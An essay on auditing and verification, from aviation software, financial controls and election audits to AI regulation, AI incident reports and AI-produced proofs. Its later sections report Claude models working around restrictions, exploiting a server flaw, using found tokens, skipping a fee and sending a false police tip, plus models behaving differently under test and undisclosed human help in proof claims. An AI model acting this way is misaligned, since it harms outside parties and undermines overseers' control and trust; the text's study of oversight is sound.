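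Under US law, a drug is "adulterated" if its maker broke the manufacturing rules, even if nothing is wrong with the tablets. FDA can ask a court to let officials seize such drugs without direct evidence of a defect. But it usually advises patients to keep taking their medicine, because the tablets may be fine and stopping could be dangerous. So FDA treats a bad process as a reason to act against the company, but only as weak evidence about any particular tablet.

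### One failure in a billion hours

Regulators use a target of about one per billion flight hours for failures that could bring down an aircraft. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) explains where this number may come from. A hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulate about 10 million hours. If each has ten systems that can fail catastrophically in ten ways, there are 100 possible causes of a crash. For none to occur in the fleet's lifetime, each must happen less than about once in a billion hours.

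Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test life-critical software. They allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, or an average of one failure per 10 billion hours. One copy of the software would run for an average of about 1.14 million years before failing, and 10,000 copies running at once would take about 114 years to produce a failure. For the target of one failure per billion hours, the 3/n rule requires three billion hours without a failure, or about 34 years with 10,000 copies.

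They also examined two shortcuts. One is to predict a program's reliability from the rate at which testers find bugs. For six test programs, finding the last bug that had to be removed would still have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years. The other is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the versions vote. As with proof-checking kernels, voting helps much less if the versions share mistakes. When Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program, they failed together far more often than they would have if their mistakes had been independent. Showing that versions almost never fail together takes as much testing as before.

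The aviation industry relies instead on a standard called DO-178. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts it as one way, but not the only way, to meet the US rules. The standard sets objectives for planning, reviews, tests and records, but does not dictate a programming language or method. More objectives apply when a failure could do more harm. The table combines Rushby's failure rates with the objectives that Brosgol and Comar (2010), in *DO-178C*, list for the 1992 version, DO-178B. The current version, DO-178C, builds on DO-178B.

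| Level | Possible effect of a failure | Tolerated rate per flight hour | Objectives | Objectives that require independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The aircraft cannot continue safely | 1 in a billion | 66 | 25 |
| B | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | 65 | 14 |
| C | Discomfort, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | 57 | 2 |

Some objectives concern how thoroughly the tests exercise the code. Suppose a line of code deploys the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after landing, if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever. At level C, one test in which both conditions are true is enough, because it runs the line. Level B adds a test in which the line does not run. Level A requires three tests (both conditions true, only the first true, and only the second true) to show that each condition can change the outcome. Testers must derive these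 tests from the requirements, so code that no test reaches may be code that no requirement calls for.

None of this explains why one more objective and some extra independence should make software a hundred times more reliable. Brosgol and Comar quote Rushby as saying that since developers cannot demonstrate how well they have done, "we'll show how hard we've tried". Rushby's paper offers a partial answer. The chance of a failure is at most the chance that the software has a dangerous flaw, multiplied by the chance that flawed software fails. Rushby considers it plausible that one program in 10,000 has such a flaw and that test flights show a flawed program fails less than once in 1,000 hours, which gives a combined rate of about one failure in 10 million hours. At that rate, aircraft software would fall about 100 times short of the target, but would still be far more reliable than testing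 alone could demonstrate.

Martyn Thomas, a software engineer, objected in 2005 that the link between the development process and the safety of the resulting software is too weak to justify any confidence. Thomas wanted certification to rest on mathematical arguments about the delivered system. DO-178C moved a little in this direction with a supplement on formal methods.

The safety record largely supports the standard. When Rushby wrote, nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to software. In the lesser incidents, the fault was essentially always in the requirements and never in the programming. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed after software repeatedly pushed their noses down. The software did what its designers had specified, but the specification allowed one faulty sensor to trigger it. Rushby suspects that experienced companies and a cautious industry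 account for part of the good record, so the standard might work less well elsewhere.

Testing can be enough when the reliability target is less extreme. Regulators of nuclear protection systems typically want evidence that the software fails less than once in 1,000 demands, which takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) warns that people who merely follow a standard when they could measure reliability may miss opportunities to reduce risk.

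### Controls and transactions

Financial auditors can check a company's figures directly, for example by counting stock or asking customers what they owe. They call these checks *substantive procedures*. They can also test the company's *controls*, such as a rule that a second employee must approve every large payment.

Auditors who get good results from testing a company's controls can do less direct checking of its transactions, and vice versa. According to the Federal Register (2010), the higher the risk of a misstatement, the lower the risk of failing to detect it must be. In a simple version of the calculation, the auditor multiplies the two risks. Suppose the auditor accepts a 5% chance that a serious misstatement exists and goes unnoticed. If weak controls leave a 50% chance of a misstatement, the direct checks can miss no more than one in ten. If strong controls reduce that chance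 to 20%, the checks can miss up to one in four, so the auditor can examine fewer transactions.

*AS 2301*, a standard from the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, requires auditors to test controls when direct checks cannot provide enough evidence, which can happen when records exist only in electronic form. Suppose a company sells downloads, and one computer system takes the orders, delivers the files and writes the accounts. An auditor can compare each sale with its order, but a fault in the system could produce false records that match.

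Besides testing controls, auditors must check the figures directly wherever they see a significant risk, including any risk of fraud, and must allow for managers who override the controls. They may not conclude that a control works because they found no errors in the figures; they have to test the control itself. The PCAOB ranks the ways to do this from weakest to strongest: asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents, and repeating the control oneself. Asking staff never suffices alone. Under the standard, auditors should also be unpredictable, for instance by arriving unannounced or checking accounts that are normally too small to attract attention.

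### Checking the count instead of the machine

If a touch-screen voting machine keeps only electronic records, an auditor has nothing to compare them with. Officials can review the machine's code and test it before the election, but they cannot check afterwards that it recorded each vote correctly.

Rivest and Wack (2006), in *On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems*, proposed that voting systems be *software-independent*, meaning that an undetected fault in the software cannot change the outcome in a way that nobody could detect. Rivest's 2008 paper of the same title suggests testing a system by imagining an enemy who can secretly replace all its software. The system fails if the enemy could then change the outcome without fear of detection. A system in which voters mark paper ballots and a scanner counts them passes, because people can count the ballots by hand. The definition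 allows software to contain errors, provided they leave evidence elsewhere.

Rivest's maxim is to verify the election results, "not the voting system". If officials insisted on software-dependent machines, Rivest would want the manufacturer to publish the code, formally prove it correct and provide a way to prove that each machine is running it. Test runs on election day would not be enough, since malicious code might receive a signal indicating whether it is being tested.

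A *risk-limiting audit* can check a reported election outcome without a full recount. Officials first set a risk limit, the highest acceptable chance that the audit confirms a wrong outcome. They then draw paper ballots at random until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough. If the evidence never becomes strong enough, they count all the ballots by hand. Colorado ran the first statewide audit of this kind in 2017.

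Suppose the machines report that Ann beat Bob by 55% to 45%, and the risk limit is 5%. In a method that Lindeman, Stark and Yates published in 2012, the auditors start with the number 1. They multiply it by 1.1 for each sampled ballot for Ann (0.55 divided by 0.5) and by 0.9 for each ballot for Bob (0.45 divided by 0.5). They stop and confirm the result once the number reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the risk limit.

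If the election was really a tie, each ballot is as likely to raise the number by 10% as to lower it by 10%, so the number's average stays at 1. A number that is never negative and averages 1 can reach 20 in at most one case in 20, so the audit confirms a wrong result at most 5% of the time. If Bob really won, the chance is even lower.

If Ann really has 55%, the number tends to grow by about 0.5% per ballot and takes about 600 ballots on average to reach 20. For example, 330 ballots for Ann and 270 for Bob bring it to 20.2. The audit needs about the same number of ballots for ten million voters as for 100,000, but it needs about 60,000 if the margin is one point instead of ten.

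An election audit also relies on things it doesn't check. If someone swapped the paper ballots before the audit, the sample would confirm the wrong winner, so officials still need records of who had access to the ballots. Software can also cause problems that the ballots don't reveal. In Rivest's example, an electronic list of voters keeps no paper record, so auditors would have to trust its software for the number of people who voted.

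### Decisions that need a reason

A correct decision can still be unlawful if nobody explains it. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an applicant refused a loan is entitled to the specific reasons, whether or not they would have repaid it. The reasons must be the ones the lender actually used, so a plausible explanation invented afterwards does not comply. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a circular confirming that these requirements apply to decisions by complex algorithms. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (2026), a position paper on AI regulation, notes that the bureau later withdrew the circular. The withdrawal did not change the law.

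Lending decisions would be difficult to check by their output, because nobody learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. An applicant who is given the reasons for a rejection can point out that a missed payment was somebody else's, or find out what to change before applying again.

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a similar right when an organisation uses certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision that significantly affects them. They can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Under the Act as passed in 2024, this right applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing until December 2027 at the latest the rules on which systems count as high-risk. The right may have little effect before those rules apply, because it is limited to high-risk systems.

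### Must regulators understand the model?

Explaining one decision is a smaller task than explaining how a model works inside. *The Open-Box Fallacy* argues that regulators should not require the larger explanation before allowing AI to be used. Hospitals let surgeons operate without a theory of how surgeons' brains work, relying on exams, supervised practice, monitoring, liability and the power to withdraw a licence. The paper proposes six comparable conditions for AI: permission limited to a particular use, independent checks, monitoring, a named party responsible, a way to appeal, and a procedure for withdrawing permission. A system that fails any required condition should not get permission, however well it meets the others.

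The paper also questions how much insight into a model helps. In one medical study it cites, knowing what a model represented internally did not make its answers safe. Researchers could detect hazards from the model's internal workings at a rate 53 percentage points higher than the rate at which its output reflected them.

The weakness of the surgeon comparison is that an exam is useful only if skill on it carries over to the job. The paper cites an experiment in which AI helped consultants with many tasks but made them 19 percentage points less likely to solve one that looked similar. The paper concludes that regulators should approve specific uses instead of whole models. That is sensible where mistakes become visible, but follow-up is often lacking even in medicine. A 2024 review found that only 62 of 692 FDA-approved AI devices had a documented plan for a forward-looking study of their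 performance after release.

The paper makes one exception. It accepts that looking inside a model may be the most direct way to detect deceptive aims, and calls such evidence necessary where nothing else is reliable. This exception could matter more than the rule for an AI agent with wide access to a company's systems, since the first visible failure might be serious.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

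The FDA's sampling problem takes a different form with AI. All copies of a model are identical, and testing does not use them up, but nobody can test every input. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one request in a million, a test of 100,000 typical requests will miss the problem about 90% of the time. A service that handles a billion requests a day would give about 1,000 such answers. Butler and Finelli described the same difficulty, which is a good reason to examine more than test results.

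What else AI auditors should examine is less clear. A drug company can learn how mixing time affects the dose, but nobody has comparable knowledge of which training produces an honest model. Proof that a developer followed its training procedure is therefore less useful than proof that a factory followed a validated process. Under DO-178, developers are also expected to trace each piece of code to a requirement, and nobody can do this for the billions of numbers inside a language model. The last two versions of the standard came out 20 years apart, while AI companies replace their models within months.

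Financial audits resemble AI audits more closely than tablet testing does in one respect, because the people under audit may know what the auditor is looking for. Unlike tablets, some AI models behave differently during a test. Surprise checks therefore make sense for both companies and models. The PCAOB's ranking of evidence also applies to models. Asking a model whether it cheated gives useful but weak evidence, and rerunning its work gives stronger evidence. The assessors now embedded in AI companies can do some of this, if the companies let them choose what to rerun.

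Software independence may be the most useful idea to borrow, because it applies to systems that nobody fully understands. A company that lets an AI agent pay its bills can keep the invoices and bank statements where the agent cannot alter them. An accountant can then find a wrong payment without knowing how the agent works. But nobody can yet check a decision that a model is safe to release the way auditors check an election, because election auditors know what a correct count is and can always fall back on counting every ballot.

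## Harm done along the way, and claims about how a result was found

An accountant can find an AI agent's wrong payments by comparing invoices with bank statements, but those records would not show what else the agent did while it was online. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) gives examples of this problem, describing unwanted actions that Claude models took on real websites.

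### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had assigned it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms. On a page with a police tip form, the model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named there, though the page contained no description. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal.

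Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The police heard about it on 7 or 8 October (accounts differ) and called the delay "unacceptable". Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they then found the tip in their records. It had gone to spam, and no investigator had seen it.

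Anthropic also disclosed these cases:

- Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a scientific tool on a university's server. It found a script there that returned any file on request, used it to read the script's own code, discovered a flaw in that code and ran commands on the server.
- Claude Mythos 5 found working access tokens, which act as digital passes, in the settings file of a local government's property map. It used them to send requests directly to the server behind the map.
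- During a researcher's statistics project, Claude Mythos 5 took a token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the agency's database without paying the fee.

Anthropic calls most of this "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given.

### Why the finished task looked fine

A figure from the state agency's database is the same whether or not the user paid for it, so a statistician could recompute every result in the project, find them all correct and learn nothing about the fee. In the Philadelphia case, the assignment was to carry out an example task, and submitting a form counts as one. The police could not have told from the text alone that a language model had written it, because a real witness might have used the same words.

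A stricter instruction, such as "submit no forms", would have closed the gap in the original one, but checking the result still could not have shown whether the model obeyed. To find that out, someone would have to keep a record of what the model sent to other computers and search it.

Searching is hard at this scale. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more serious incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test was set up wrongly. Anthropic found three of these by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed some transcripts, and the fourth, from January, was found only in August, while the company was assembling material for METR.

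Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access. Reading those at a minute each would take one person more than 70 years of full-time work, so Claude reviewed them. It found no other case as serious, but that result depends on how well a Claude model recognises misbehaviour by other Claude models.

After the October cases, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring works. It is also changing its training and moving its internal agents to centrally managed computers. New tools blocked every case it had described, but this is weaker evidence that they will block new kinds of cases. Cutting internet access is cruder, but it also stops actions that nobody has anticipated. The company can do this for tests, but not for an agent that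 needs the internet to book flights for customers.

Anthropic judges that the cases it has found had "minimal real-world impact". That seems fair, though in Philadelphia a spam filter was partly responsible for the limited impact. The judgement also depends on Anthropic's reading of its own logs. Conrad Stosz of Transluce welcomed the disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification.

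### A theorem and a missing file

Mathematicians have a small version of the same problem. This Lean file deletes a document and then proves a true theorem:

```
#eval IO.FS.removeFile "thesis.tex"

theorem factors_of_8051 : 83 * 97 = 8051 :=
  rfl
```

Lean runs the first line while it compiles the file. The kernel correctly accepts the theorem, because losing a thesis doesn't change the value of 83 × 97. Buzzard's sandbox protected him from any such line in Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so he didn't have to look for one. Checking a proof doesn't require access to anything outside the sandbox, so mathematicians can isolate it without losing anything.

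### Did the AI find the proof alone?

When a company announces a proof by its AI, it often claims both that the theorem is true and that the AI found the proof with little or no help. A proof assistant's kernel can verify the first claim but not the second, because the finished proof may be identical even if a mathematician supplied the main idea.

In February 2026, First Proof, a project run by academic mathematicians, published ten problems from its members' own research, whose solutions had never been made public, and gave everyone a week to try AI systems on them. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that five of OpenAI's proofs and six from Google's Aletheia appeared correct, though experts disagreed about one of Aletheia's. In the organisers' own tests, the best public models had solved only two problems, and outside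 groups that combined several models added one more. The difference may be due to better models, better software around them, or help from the companies' mathematicians.

OpenAI wrote that it ran its model with "limited human supervision" and sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked fruitful in earlier attempts. The editor's introduction to Kolda's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* calls this strictly against the rules, which excluded human mathematical input. Google reported no human intervention. The organisers did not enforce any rules in this round and could not verify either account.

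If eight strategies look possible and only one works, a person who suggests the right one spares the model from trying the other seven, and the proof contains no record of that help.

For the second round, described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), the organisers demanded access to the systems and ran every test themselves. Each system had to be a program that called only publicly available models. The organisers started it on a fresh cloud computer that they controlled, gave it ten new problems and collected the answers within 24 hours. Nobody could step in during the run, and the organisers published the code, logs, costs and referees' reports. They rate the systems' autonomy as "near-guaranteed" in this round and "not verified" in the first. They may have stopped short of "guaranteed" partly because the models still ran on their developers' servers.

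These conditions kept some systems out. Harvard FAS reports that the organisers turned down offers to test companies' internal models, and *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉* (王, 2026) reports that Aletheia could not enter because it was not public. OpenAI was the only large company to take part. Thirty mathematicians refereed the solutions without knowing which system had written them. According to *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026), the four participating systems together solved seven of the ten problems acceptably, and the best system solved six.

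That result held for four months. First Proof (2026) reports that in the October round, again with no human input, a system called ProofCouncil solved nine of ten new problems for $1,888. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven on its own for $36. Every problem was solved by at least one system. These results show that AI can solve problems of this kind unaided, but not how much help OpenAI's model had in February.

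The organisers knew how the results were found because they controlled the process from the start, which is much easier than reconstructing it afterwards. Most announced results come without such controls. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao's complaints, made in a 2026 lecture, that companies announce successes and not failures, often leave out the cost, and don't publish the exchanges that would reveal human guidance. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems the same 68 open problems, with $300 for each problem and no human guidance. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the others solved none. The low score doesn't contradict First Proof's results, because the problems in First Proof all had short proofs that somebody already knew.

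OpenAI answered some of these complaints when it released its papers in October 2026. It disclosed that it had tried about 4,000 problems to get results on 372, a success rate of about 9%. But according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), only ten of the proofs came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. Readers have to trust the company's account of how the model found the others.

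### Who gets the credit?

The only author named on those papers is "OpenAI". A company can take responsibility for an error, and OpenAI withdrew three of the papers after errors were found. But readers can't tell from its name who chose the problem, whether anyone suggested an approach, or whom to ask about a difficult step. A hiring committee also couldn't tell whether an employee had contributed a decisive idea or only started the program.

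People whose work a model has used also deserve credit. Tamara Kolda, who contributed a problem to First Proof's first round, found that two AI systems had solved it with a technique she hadn't used in her own solution, and that neither had cited a source. Because their answers resembled each other, she suspected that the technique was already known, and she had to find the publication herself.

The mathematician Richard Schwartz wrote a problem for the second round that resembled a conjecture he had solved after about four years of intermittent work. Three systems solved the new problem by adapting his published proof. Several solutions borrowed the proof's wording and its labels B, T, D and H without citing it. Abouzaid and colleagues say that referees would have flagged this borrowing as plagiarism if a person had submitted the solutions.

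An output check can catch copied wording because a reader only has to compare the two texts. Borrowed ideas are harder to spot, particularly after translation into Lean, whose kernel accepts proofs without citations. Systems have become better at citing sources, but in October referees found the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions.

### What mathematicians want besides a certificate

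The sum of the first n odd numbers is n². For example, 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. One can verify this with algebra, since adding the next odd number, 2n + 1, to n² gives (n + 1)². One can also picture an n × n square of tiles, where adding an L-shaped border of 2n + 1 tiles along two sides makes the next square. Both arguments are valid, but the picture suggests what to try next. Enlarging an n × n × n cube to the next size takes three square faces, three edges and a corner, or 3n² + 3n + 1 blocks, so 1, 7, 19 and 37 add up to 4³.

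The geometer William Thurston argued in his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* that the aim of mathematics is to advance human understanding. He thought people argued over the four-colour theorem mainly because they knew it was true but still wanted to understand why, and that doubts about the proof had little to do with it.

Early in his career, Thurston proved strong theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, faster than he explained the ideas behind them. Other mathematicians began to leave the subject, and some advised students to avoid it because Thurston was "cleaning it out". He came to think that his colleagues wanted ways of thinking they could use themselves, as well as the answers he had given them. In his later work on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into sharing the background.

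The same worry applies to Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had understood when the Lean community accepted it in November 2026. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, is more hopeful. He imagines a library of every possible proof, written by superintelligent AIs. Mathematicians there could prove nothing new, but Litt expects they would be thrilled and get straight to work on understanding the proofs. He told Scientific American that his job "wouldn't even change at all".

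On this view, an explanation can come later and from someone else. There is some precedent, since other people found the simpler proof of the four-colour theorem two decades after the first, and the much shorter version of the Riemann proof took only five days. But a shorter proof may not explain the result, and the simpler four-colour proof still relied on a computer. People may also leave a subject before anyone explains it, as Thurston found.

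A theorem can be explained without the history of its discovery. The picture of the tiles is just as useful if its inventor found the formula by trial and error. Mathematicians who ask for understanding are therefore mostly asking for an explanation, which is another output they can judge by reading it. First Proof's referees did this in October when they scored exposition separately from correctness. ProofCouncil got nine of the ten problems right, but its average exposition score was negative on a third of its answers.
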